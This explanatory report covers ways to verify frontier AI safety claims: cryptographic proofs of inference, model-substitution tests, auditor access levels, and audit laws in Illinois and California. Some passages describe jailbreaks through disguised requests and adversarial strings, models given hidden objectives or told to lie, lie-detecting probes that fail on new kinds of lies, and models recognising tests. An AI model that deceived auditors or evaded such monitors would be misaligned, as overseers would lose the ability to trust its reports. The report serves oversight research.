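| ezkl, 2024 | nanoGPT | 250,000 | One new token | 46 minutes | 0.7 MB |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 141 MB |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds | 19 MB |

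The FlashProve time is an average, because the system proves requests in batches of 24. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, which makes it easier to prove than a model of the same size that uses all of them. Hardware differs between the rows, so better mathematics accounts for only part of the improvement. Solberg estimates that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter and token.

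Proofs still take far more computation than ordinary use of a model. FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time as a standard setup, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Sable needs 41 to 50 times as much, which comes to 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Recent enclaves, by contrast, usually slow a model by only a few percent. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) concludes that full zero-knowledge proofs suit on-demand audits, where people want lasting evidence that doesn't depend on trusting hardware. It recommends enclaves where people trust the hardware, and random sampling for services that answer requests constantly.

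The two new systems also prove different things. According to Solberg, whose company built Sable, a FlashProve proof normally checks only one token, the one the model ranks as most likely to come next. An optional setting checks every token in a reply, but against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check the random choices that chatbots make between likely words, and a reply that has been cut short still passes. Sable checks the whole reply, including the random choices and the stopping point, but it isn't zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model's weights. For now, a company with a secret model would have to use FlashProve and accept the weaker check.

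A more basic problem is that both systems prove the output of a near-copy of the model. Proofs require exact whole-number arithmetic, but companies normally run their models with rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and the number of requests in a batch. Solberg found that Sable's whole-number copy of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most likely token at only 86.3% of positions. Copies of two other Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the differences may often be harmless. But a proven refusal rate of 98% would apply only to the copy, and someone would have to measure the original's rate separately. A company could avoid this by running the whole-number copy for customers.

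In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) instead tries to prove the original calculation, allowing a small rounding error at each step. The prototype took about 450 seconds to generate a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and Song has not yet shown that this version of the proof hides everything it should. The method is promising because companies could keep their existing software, but it is much less developed than the other two.

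### Checking that customers get the tested model

A company could prove an excellent score for one model and then give customers a cheaper one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions a version of this called fairwashing, in which a company shows auditors an unbiased model but uses a biased one for everyone else. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two examples in which the developer isn't to blame: a routing service that secretly switches models to save money and an attacker who tampers with the replies.

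Outsiders can check whether a service has switched models by comparing answers. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin (2024) developed a statistical method for this in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester repeatedly sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the suspected service, then measures how similar the answers are, for example by counting the positions where they have the same character. If both sets of answers come from the same model, answers from different sets should be about as similar as answers from the same set.

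For example, suppose the average similarity is 0.60 within the trusted set, 0.62 within the suspect set and 0.55 between the two. The test result is the sum of the first two figures minus twice the third, which is 0.12. To judge whether this could be chance, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two random sets many times and see how often the result is as large. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and found that 11 gave a different pattern of answers from the weights Meta had released.

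This method needs no cooperation from the company, but it works best when a service has changed most of its answers. If only 1% of answers came from the other model, the result in the example would shrink from 0.12 to 0.000012, because it depends on the square of that share. Song notes that users can't detect rare substitutions from the text alone. Testers also need a trusted copy of the model or, if the model is secret, enough answers saved by an auditor during the original test. A positive result doesn't show why the answers differ, since the company may have compressed the model or changed a setting.

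#### Spot checks with proofs

Proofs are much better at catching rare substitutions. South and colleagues suggest that customers or auditors challenge a company to prove that particular answers came from the tested model. Suppose 1% of answers come from another model, and an auditor picks 300 answers at random. The chance that all 300 are genuine is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so the auditor has a 95.1% chance of picking at least one that the company can't prove. If only 0.1% of answers came from another model, the auditor would need about 3,000 proofs to have the same chance. The number of proofs needed is the same whether the company gives a million answers a day or a billion.

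Spot checks are therefore affordable even though proving every answer isn't. At Sable's estimated price, proving 300 answers of 4,096 tokens each would cost about $19. FlashProve could process 300 requests of 1,024 tokens each in about 47 minutes on one GPU, although checking whole replies would require the optional setting. Proofs for the largest secret models may cost considerably more.

The calculation holds only if the company can't influence which answers the auditor checks. The company has to commit to a complete log of its answers before the auditor chooses, for example by publishing a hash of the log, and customers should be able to confirm that their own answers are in it. A missing proof has to count as a failure, or the company could blame a technical fault whenever the auditor picked a bad answer. Rounding errors can make an honest answer fail, but Song aims for this to happen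 in no more than about one in a million answers, so an honest company would almost never fail a check of 300.

A random sample of all answers can miss a substitution that affects one customer. If that customer receives 0.1% of the answers, all from a cheaper model, 300 random checks have only a 26% chance of including one of them. The customer would do better to demand proofs of a few of their own answers.

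Song applies the same idea within a single answer by checking a random selection of the model's calculations. A hash of the company's own work determines the selection, so anyone can check the proof later, but a dishonest company can also keep trying until it gets a lucky selection. To guard against up to 2^64 attempts, Song's standard setting requires 105 checks in each of three categories. Even then, a company could take shortcuts in just under half of the calculation every time and still pass. Reducing that limit to 10% would require 691 checks per category.

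Anchuri and colleagues' method is much faster but gives a weaker guarantee. The company commits to every intermediate value in the calculation. The auditor picks one value from the output, recalculates it from the values that feed into it, picks one of those, and continues back to the input. This takes milliseconds. In experiments with image classifiers and Llama-2-7B, the method reliably caught models that behaved very differently from the expected one. However, it may miss a similar model, and it reveals some of the secret values to the auditor. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) instead makes full proofs of randomly chosen layers and tested this only once on a 70-billion-parameter model.

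### Proving what a model learned from

A novelist who suspects that a company trained its model on her books usually has to take the company's word for what was in the data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues designed ZkAudit, which lets a company prove its answers to questions about its training data without releasing the data. The company first publishes a commitment to each item in its training set and uses public random numbers to fix the order in which it will train on the items. As it trains the model, it proves that each update to the weights follows from the committed data. It then publishes a commitment to the finished weights. Anyone can then propose a question about the data, such as whether it contains a particular passage, and the company can publish the answer with a proof.

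ZkAudit worked on small models, with costs as low as $108 for those that classify images and $10 for those that recommend films. It was slow even at that size. For one of the image models, proving a training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic.

Applying this to a frontier model is far from feasible. At FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens per second, proving only that a model had read 33 trillion tokens would take about 9,500 years on one GPU. Thousands of GPUs could share the work, but training requires much more calculation than reading, and proofs for the largest models would be slower still. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives proving times for training models with up to 13 billion parameters, but these are sums of measurements of individual operations on artificial data, not times from proving a complete training run.

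A proof of training would also leave some of the novelist's questions unanswered. A search for an exact passage could miss a translation or a paraphrase. ZkAudit lets a company start from a public model that somebody else trained, and the proof then doesn't cover the data used to train that model. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues add that their system can't detect data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training set. The proof would still be correct, because the company did train on the poisoned data.

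### A valid proof about a bad test

Suppose a company proves that its model refused 980 of 1,000 dangerous requests, and that customers get the same model. All the requests were blunt. When the company disguised the same requests as scenes from a novel, the model refused only 600, but the company didn't publish that result. The proof is valid, but a reader who took it as evidence that the model is safe would be badly misled. South and colleagues acknowledge that a proven evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

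The rule for marking replies can also mislead readers. If it checks only for the words "I can't help", a reply that begins with them and then gives the recipe anyway will count as a refusal, even though the proof is valid. Publishing the rule would let readers test it on their own examples.

Proofs wouldn't stop a company from testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena. A public register of model fingerprints would help only if the company registered every version before testing it.

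Unreported tests are the hardest to rule out. A cryptographic proof covers a particular calculation, so it can't establish that a company ran no other tests, which would require accounting for everything its staff did on all its computers.

Letting a regulator choose the test would remove much of the problem. In ZkAudit, the company commits to its data and weights before anyone proposes a question. A regulator could likewise wait until the company had published its model's fingerprint, then draw 1,000 safety-test requests at random from a secret pool of 100,000 that included disguised ones. The company couldn't pick a flattering test or adjust that version of the model to suit the questions. But it would see the 1,000 requests when it ran them, so the regulator would have to retire them and keep adding new ones to the pool.

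## How much access an outside auditor needs

A regulator who draws secret requests at random can stop a company from choosing a flattering test, but still sees only the model's replies. If the model refuses 980 of 1,000 requests, the regulator needs deeper access to find out whether the model recognised that it was being tested, or what the company's own staff found when they tried harder to make it comply. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". The code does not define what this means in practice, as Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) point out in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank.

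### Degrees of access

Each kind of access lets an auditor check something different about the 98% claim:

| What the auditor gets | What it could add |
|---|---|
| Replies | A recount of the refusals, and answers to new requests |
| Probabilities of each possible next token | How close the model came to answering a request it refused |
| Activations, the numbers a model's layers calculate as it produces a reply | Signs that the model recognised the test or knew an answer it withheld |
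| Weights | How little retraining it takes to remove the refusals |
| Training data | Whether the company trained the model on the test requests |
| Internal documents | Tests that the company ran but did not publish |
| Logs | How the model treats real users, and which version they get |
| Conversations with staff | Why the company chose this test, and whether anyone objected |

Auditors with black-box access see only the model's replies. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as probabilities or a few activations, and white-box access includes all the activations and weights. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but companies often show users only a summary. The four companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gave the evaluators the full reasoning of their most capable internal models.

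Hurel and colleagues use a three-level scale that Jacob Charnock and colleagues proposed in January 2026. Black-box access comes with basic documentation, grey-box access with more detail on training and safeguards, and white-box access with training data and the company's internal findings. The scale gives companies and auditors a common vocabulary, but it combines materials that an auditor may need separately. For example, an auditor checking whether a company hid six of its ten tests needs the internal documents but not the model's weights.

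An auditor may also need a version of the model without safeguards, and white-box access to the ordinary version is only a partial substitute.

### The argument that black-box access is not enough

Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues made the best-known case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They first argue that auditors can try almost none of the possible requests, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 requests of only 20 tokens. Auditors therefore have to guess where the problems are, and their guesses reflect their own assumptions.

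Most of those requests are gibberish, but in 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found meaningless strings of characters that made models answer requests they would normally refuse. They found these strings using gradients, which are calculated from a model's weights and show which small changes would make a particular reply more likely. Someone guessing at random would be very unlikely to find them.

An auditor can't tell from a reply alone why the model gave it. A model might refuse a request because it detects the danger or because the request contains the word "bomb". The auditor can test the second explanation by changing the word, but there are many other possible explanations, and Casper and colleagues warn that black-box methods can lead auditors to the wrong one. With white-box access, the auditor can look for the calculation that produced the refusal, or retrain a copy of the model to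 see whether a hidden ability comes back.

Casper and colleagues conclude that black-box access alone cannot support a rigorous audit. They say auditors also need "outside-the-box" information, such as training methods, internal test results and details of how the company uses the model. With this information, auditors know where to look and can assess the company's decisions as well as its product.

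The argument for giving auditors deeper access is much stronger for showing that a model is safe than for showing that it is dangerous. Anyone with an account can prove that a model can produce harmful replies by finding one. It is much harder to show from the outside that a model lacks an ability or has no hidden objective.

The evidence that auditors need deeper access is mixed. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, while a team limited to ordinary queries failed. This supports deeper access, but it doesn't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference. They also cite a study in which lie detectors that used a model's internals only slightly outperformed detectors that didn't. Auditors without access to a model's weights can sometimes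 use findings from open models. Zou and colleagues found adversarial strings on open models, and some also worked on commercial models whose weights they had never seen.

#### Theft, copying and privacy

Companies object that an auditor with access to the weights could steal them or let someone else steal them. The concern has some basis, since Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023 and the weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can use white-box methods without taking the weights away. The company can run the auditors' tools on its own servers, or admit the auditors to a secure site and bind them by contract. A secure enclave is another option.

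Copying is harder to prevent because it doesn't require the weights. A competitor can train its own model on another model's replies, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have distilled OpenAI's models. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer from each of two OpenAI models for less than $20 by sending queries through the public interface. Black-box access isn't safe either, although an auditor who learned the training methods could reveal much more.

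Privacy is mainly a concern for training data and logs. A company can remove names before an audit, but the auditor then has to trust that it removed nothing else. If the auditor instead searched the originals on the company's premises and took away only totals, users would be protected about as well and the company would have less opportunity to hide things.

### Measuring what access is worth

Deeper access can help an auditor, but the argument so far doesn't establish how much it helps or whether something else could replace it. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues tried to measure this by simulating audits. For each audit, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied three resources: the parts of the model the probe could see, the number of queries, and the size of the probe, which represented the auditor's computing power. They ran each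 combination 64 times with different random choices.

#### Unfair predictions

The first audit estimated a model's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. If a bank's model approves 60% of one group and 50% of another, the gap is 0.10. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) with different gaps, and gave the probe the results of 4 to 100 queries.

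Access to the models' internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries.

Access to the model's internals mattered least here because the fairness gap is a difference in outputs. If an auditor tested the bank's model on 50 people from each group, they would measure the ten-point gap with a standard error of about ten points. Testing 5,000 from each would reduce the standard error to about one point, without access to the internals.

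#### Substituted answers

In the second audit, a dishonest developer sometimes ran the model on a different input from the one the auditor had sent, then reported that answer. For example, the auditor might ask about a loan applicant whom the model would reject, and the developer might send back the approval of a similar applicant. The researchers trained another 1,500 small classifiers for this test. For each false answer, they chose a similar input that got the opposite result with about the same confidence, so that it would look plausible.

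They scored the probe by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

With only the model's yes-or-no answer, the probe scored about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. Access to the raw score behind the answer added 0.08 on average. Among the hidden layers, which are the steps between a model's input and its output, the one nearest the output added 0.06, the middle one added almost nothing, and the one nearest the input added 0.05. Using more than about 100 queries per model brought little further benefit, and larger probes rarely helped.

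Access mattered most here because an auditor can't tell from a lone "approve" which applicant the model assessed. The early layers still contain traces of the input, so the probe could detect a mismatch with the applicant in the query. But the average score with full access was only about 0.69, far too low to accuse a company of fraud over a single answer. The test also assumes that the developer hands over the real activations from the substituted input. Inventing a consistent set of activations would be harder than changing one answer, but an auditor would still want an enclave or a cryptographic proof to rule it out.

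#### Lies told by language models

The third audit used four openly available language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The researchers used transcripts in which users asked whether statements were true. Some models had hidden instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly.

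Giving the probe access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised its AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 when the probe had no access to hidden layers, but only 0.06 when it did. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

Full access helped much more with Mistral than with Gemma, because the probe scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma when it used only the text of the replies. A legal minimum for auditor access based on tests of one model could therefore be too low for another.

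The probe did much worse on kinds of lies it had not trained on. With full access and the most data, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new setting, models lied by giving different answers under pressure than they gave in neutral conditions. The probe detected those lies no better than chance on Llama and Mistral, and extra access made it slightly worse. A likely reason is that the probe had partly learned to recognise the effect of an instruction to lie, which is absent when a model lies for some other reason.

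### When one resource can replace another

Goyal and colleagues plot their results as level curves, each joining combinations of resources that produce an equally good audit. If the same curve passes through little access with many queries and more access with few queries, the auditor can substitute one combination for the other. If the curves run parallel to the axis for some resource, adding more of that resource doesn't improve the audit.

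In the lie detection results, 3,000 transcripts without any hidden layers gave an average score of 0.90, while 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.92. A company that refused to reveal a hidden layer could therefore almost make up for it by supplying 30 times as many transcripts, but reaching 0.98 took both the hidden layer and the 3,000 transcripts. In the manipulation test, more queries didn't help at all when the auditor saw only yes-or-no answers.

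Negotiations often get stuck on whether an auditor may inspect the model's internals. An auditor investigating bias could reasonably give up that access in return for far more queries, but one who suspects that the company is faking its answers should not give it up.

The exact exchange rates are much less reliable than the general pattern. The researchers ran simulations in which they already knew the right answers, but an auditor of a secret model might not have thousands of known lies to learn from. The classifiers in the first two audits had only five inputs and three small hidden layers. The researchers also needed more than 1,000 similar models to train the probes, and no auditor will have that many frontier models.

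The results are lower bounds in that a better method might find more with the same resources. However, the curves show the best of 64 runs, chosen by performance on the final test. A real auditor couldn't know which run was best, so the curves somewhat overstate what an auditor would find. The study didn't test training data, documents, staff interviews or retraining, which are central to Casper and colleagues' case. It therefore can't show that a single hidden layer is enough for a full safety audit.

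### What can go wrong

Deeper access also creates more ways to cause harm. The RUSI taskforce held three workshops in late 2025 with AI companies, evaluators and security specialists, and then rated how far each kind of access would help an attacker. Part of the result looks like this:

| Access | Theft of the model | Reconstruction of the company's methods | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
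|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and replies | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |

A dash means the taskforce gave no rating. It also rated two dangers that can make all the others worse: an attacker stealing an auditor's login details, and access that stays open after the audit ends.

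Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative because they rest mostly on expert judgement and many of the examples don't come from auditing. Google, whose models auditors want to examine, supported the project financially.

The categories are also too broad for deciding individual requests. "Reading internals" covers both a full copy of the weights and a few activations, but only the first gives a thief a working model. An auditor who needs one hidden layer to look for lies would pose a much smaller risk than the "high" rating suggests, if the company limits how many measurements leave its servers. An auditor who wants to retrain the model can work on an isolated copy that the company deletes afterwards, so no customer would use the altered version.

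Attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used a substantial amount of credit on public models. In May, other attackers searched its systems for weaknesses and tried to reach internal data through an entry point left open by mistake. METR believes that neither group obtained anything sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

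### Ways to grant access safely

A *tiered interface* gives the auditor only the functions that the task requires. A fairness auditor might get a million queries, while one testing for deception might get fewer queries but also access to one hidden layer. The taskforce recommends interfaces tailored to each test, hardware security keys and access that expires automatically. The weakness is that auditors must say in advance what they need, and the company decides whether to agree.

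A *reading room* suits material too sensitive to send out. Lawyers in patent cases use a similar arrangement, in which an expert reads the other side's source code on a computer with no internet connection and takes away only limited notes. An AI company could do the same with internal test results, training records and logs. This works well for documents but badly for experiments, which may take days of computing and need the auditor's own software. The company also controls the computer and could see which files the auditor focused on.

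Vetting an auditor's staff reduces the risk of leaks whatever the technical arrangement. METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only a few colleagues may see. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. But this secrecy means fewer colleagues can notice a mistake. If the company does the vetting, it could also exclude its critics, so a government security clearance would be fairer.

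Some safeguards against leaks conflict with the audit. Hurel and colleagues recommend recording auditors' sessions and reviewing their queries for signs of copying, and they make the developer alone responsible for the technical controls. A developer that reads those records learns what the auditor is testing and could adjust the model or its explanations before the audit ends. A third party could instead hold the records and open them only if there is reason to suspect a leak.

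### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier developers give outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), this access would let evaluators watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release and speak directly to staff.

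The main benefit of embedding evaluators in a company is that they might discover what it didn't disclose. By attending meetings and reading internal messages, they might learn of unpublished tests, which cryptographic proofs can't reveal. They could also check whether staff follow the company's safety policy when nobody has prepared for a visit.

Anthropic's first two choices of evaluator show different problems with independence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the consulting firm Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. Anthropic (2025) had already announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 of the firm's staff on Claude. An unfavourable finding could therefore damage a product that Accenture helps its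 clients use. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet.

METR, the second choice, has weaker financial ties to the companies it assesses. It relies on donations and, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, accepts no payment for risk assessments, although companies have given it free access to their models. In October, six of its staff began working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions. However, it can require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

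Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR shares a building with some of them, which it discloses. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time.

The most serious objection is that embedded evaluators depend on the company's permission, which gives them a reason to avoid some disagreements with it. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors answer to a government, and a bank can't remove them for asking awkward questions. A law that guaranteed access would remove much of that pressure. Until there is one, a company could at least promise to announce publicly when it ends an evaluator's access and why.

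Social ties are a risk, but they haven't prevented disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was based on extensive access, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outsiders have a harder time judging whether such conclusions are right because the evaluators can't publish everything they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), another assessment released the same day, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company relies on evaluators to see such information and report their reasoning to the public because some of it could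 help malicious people or is commercially sensitive.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators with inside access should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not only their verdict. Outside scientists could then judge the evaluators, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, also doubts that verification is the right aim yet, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to prove or disprove. On this view, evaluators need broad access to investigate questions the company hasn't asked, which favours embedding them in the company over giving them a narrow interface for checking one number.

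Embedding a few evaluators doesn't remove the need for many outside ones. The fairness experiment suggests that independent testers with plenty of queries can do some audits almost as well as people who see the internals. It makes sense to leave those audits to independent testers and use embedded evaluators for what queries can't reveal, such as unpublished tests and decisions about training.

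## What an audit certifies, and who oversees the auditors

Even an evaluator who works in an AI company's offices usually can't publish most of what they read there. In a confidential audit, as in an audit of company accounts, the auditor keeps the evidence private and publishes a conclusion about it.

For the running example, the published conclusion might be that the auditor examined the records behind the 98% refusal rate and found the figure accurate. Readers then have to rely on the auditor instead of the records, which is reasonable only if:

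- the auditor saw enough to reach the conclusion;
- the auditor was competent to judge the evidence;
- the auditor was independent of the company;
- the auditor could have reported an unfavourable result.

A made-up example shows why the last two conditions matter. Suppose 100 companies make safety claims, 20 of the claims are false, and auditors catch 18 of them. If the auditors report everything they find, 82 companies get a favourable report, and 2 of those reports (2.4%) are wrong. Suppose instead that auditors soften half of their bad findings because they fear losing the client. Nine more false claims pass, so 11 of 91 favourable reports (12%) are wrong. Better tests would barely help, because even auditors who caught all 20 false claims would pass ten of them.

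### How an accurate audit can mislead

An auditor can be right about everything they examined and still give a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four common forms.

The auditor may examine the safest product but not a riskier one, such as an internal research model or a version customised for one client. The company may change the system after the audit, for example by relaxing a filter or connecting a new tool. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request in one chat but help with it when it is split into harmless-looking pieces across several chats. A company may also protect its public interface well but store its model weights carelessly.

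For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess whole companies. They also want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when one of them stops being true. A finding that the model refuses 98% of dangerous requests might lapse as soon as the company changes the system prompt.

### Four levels of assurance

Accountants distinguish between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance. With limited assurance, the accountant reports only that they found nothing suspicious. Brundage and colleagues propose a longer scale for AI, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

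| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Time | Feasibility, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, mainly through its replies, plus a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | Weeks to a few months | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems, some internals, samples of logs, decision records, staff interviews | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Months | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
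| AAL-3, high | Any system, process or decision, with full access to models and continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years | Uncertain, perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Everything, including the hardware, with unannounced inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has a completely new way to cheat | Continuous | Uncertain, perhaps late 2027 |

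They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Several of them work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the proposal.

Suppose the company behind the 98% claim ran ten tests and published the best four. An AAL-1 auditor would send the model new dangerous requests, with and without the company's filters, and might well get a similar refusal rate. This would show that the published figure was plausible, but the auditor would learn nothing about the other six tests because they would be relying on the company's account of its own testing.

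At AAL-2, the auditor would rerun some of the company's tests and ask to see the log. If the log listed all ten tests and the auditor picked three at random, the chance that all three came from the published four would be 4 in 120, or about 3%, so the auditor would almost certainly find an unpublished test. But AAL-2 assumes that nobody is actively deceiving the auditor. If somebody had deleted the six unpublished tests from the log, no sample of it would reveal them.

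An AAL-3 auditor could read internal messages about safety and interview anyone involved, so to hide the six tests, the company would have to keep them out of years of conversation as well as the log. AAL-3 also includes compute accounting, which tracks what the company uses its computers for. That would help expose a secret training run, but probably not a test of 1,000 requests, which takes a negligible share of a large company's computing power.

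Only AAL-4 aims to catch deception on this scale. The company's computers would log every job in records that nobody could alter unnoticed, and inspectors would take apart samples of the hardware to look for tampering. These measures would be excessive for checking one refusal rate, but Brundage and colleagues compare them to checks on an arms control treaty and suggest that they might one day support an agreement between the United States and China.

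AAL-2 seems to be the highest level anyone has come close to. METR's staff at Anthropic have much of the access it requires, and in some ways more. But Brundage and colleagues also expect AAL-2 auditors to be accredited, and the first American state to plan an official designation has until 2028 to write the criteria. METR's arrangement falls short of AAL-3 as well, because Anthropic controls METR's access and some of what METR can publish.

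### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the only state that requires frontier developers to undergo an audit. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Both Anthropic and OpenAI supported the law, according to Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*

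Under the act the Illinois General Assembly passed, the auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with one section. As in California, that section mainly requires the company to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the company writes most of the standard it is audited against. If its framework called for a test with 1,000 blunt requests and the company ran it, the auditor could find that the company had complied, however easy the test was.

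The same section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the dangerous requests were about biological weapons, an auditor who found the six unpublished tests could report that the 98% claim was misleading. Checking for such statements may be the most useful part of the audit, because it lets the auditor look beyond the company's own promises. Incident reporting comes under a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported every required incident to the state.

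The law gives auditors fairly good access. The auditor must get all "reasonably necessary" materials, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. To protect its secrets, the company can make the auditor read documents on its premises and forbid copying or even note-taking. An auditor who can't take notes will find it hard to show later how they reached their conclusion. The law also doesn't name anyone to quickly settle disputes over what is necessary.

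Its rule on competence is weaker. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Accountants have detailed standards of that kind, but AI safety auditors don't, and officials don't check an auditor's qualifications before the work begins. Malackowski and Malackowski object that the act describes a profession that doesn't exist.

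To keep the audit independent, neither the auditor nor the company may have a "financial interest" in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The act doesn't define a financial interest. Owning shares would surely count, but it is less clear whether a relationship like Accenture's with Anthropic would, in which the auditor is a major customer and business partner. The law also lets a company hire a different auditor every year, so it could drop one that had criticised it.

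The auditor must describe any material departure from the requirements, and the company must publish the report and a summary within 30 days of receiving the report. This makes a bad result hard to hide completely. However, the company makes the redactions and sends the state the redacted version. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the company can still redact it for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety. Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests, which suggests that lawmakers expected officials to have some. But the act gives officials no explicit right to demand one.

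A company must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years. If it fails to have the audit done, it faces the act's usual fines, as Levi and colleagues explain. The act sets no deadline for finishing the report, so the public may not see the first ones until well after January 2028.

A federal law could replace these audits in Illinois only if it required equivalent ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, the best-known federal bill, may not meet that condition. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls it a meaningful step forward but objects that it lacks "truly independent verification".

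### Registering auditors in California and Virginia

California has taken the opposite approach to Illinois. Two laws that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 regulate AI auditors, but neither requires frontier developers to hire one.

SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) tells the agency to consider applicants' expertise, conflicts of interest and independence, and to write procedures for suspending a designation for misconduct, poor records or lapses in cybersecurity. These organisations can charge the companies they assess reasonable market rates. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited under the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive. This gives companies a reason to buy an audit voluntarily,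 and perhaps to look for a lenient one.

The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors can sell or conduct an audit of the controls an AI system needs in order to comply with California law. Registration requires little more than contact details, a list of certifications and a description of the auditor's methods, and there is no exam. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register.

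The independence rules in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) are stricter than those in Illinois. They forbid any financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's judgement, which comes much closer to covering a business partnership. Auditors can't assess systems they helped to build. Anyone who had a significant role in the work under audit can't join the audit team until 12 months after leaving the company. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

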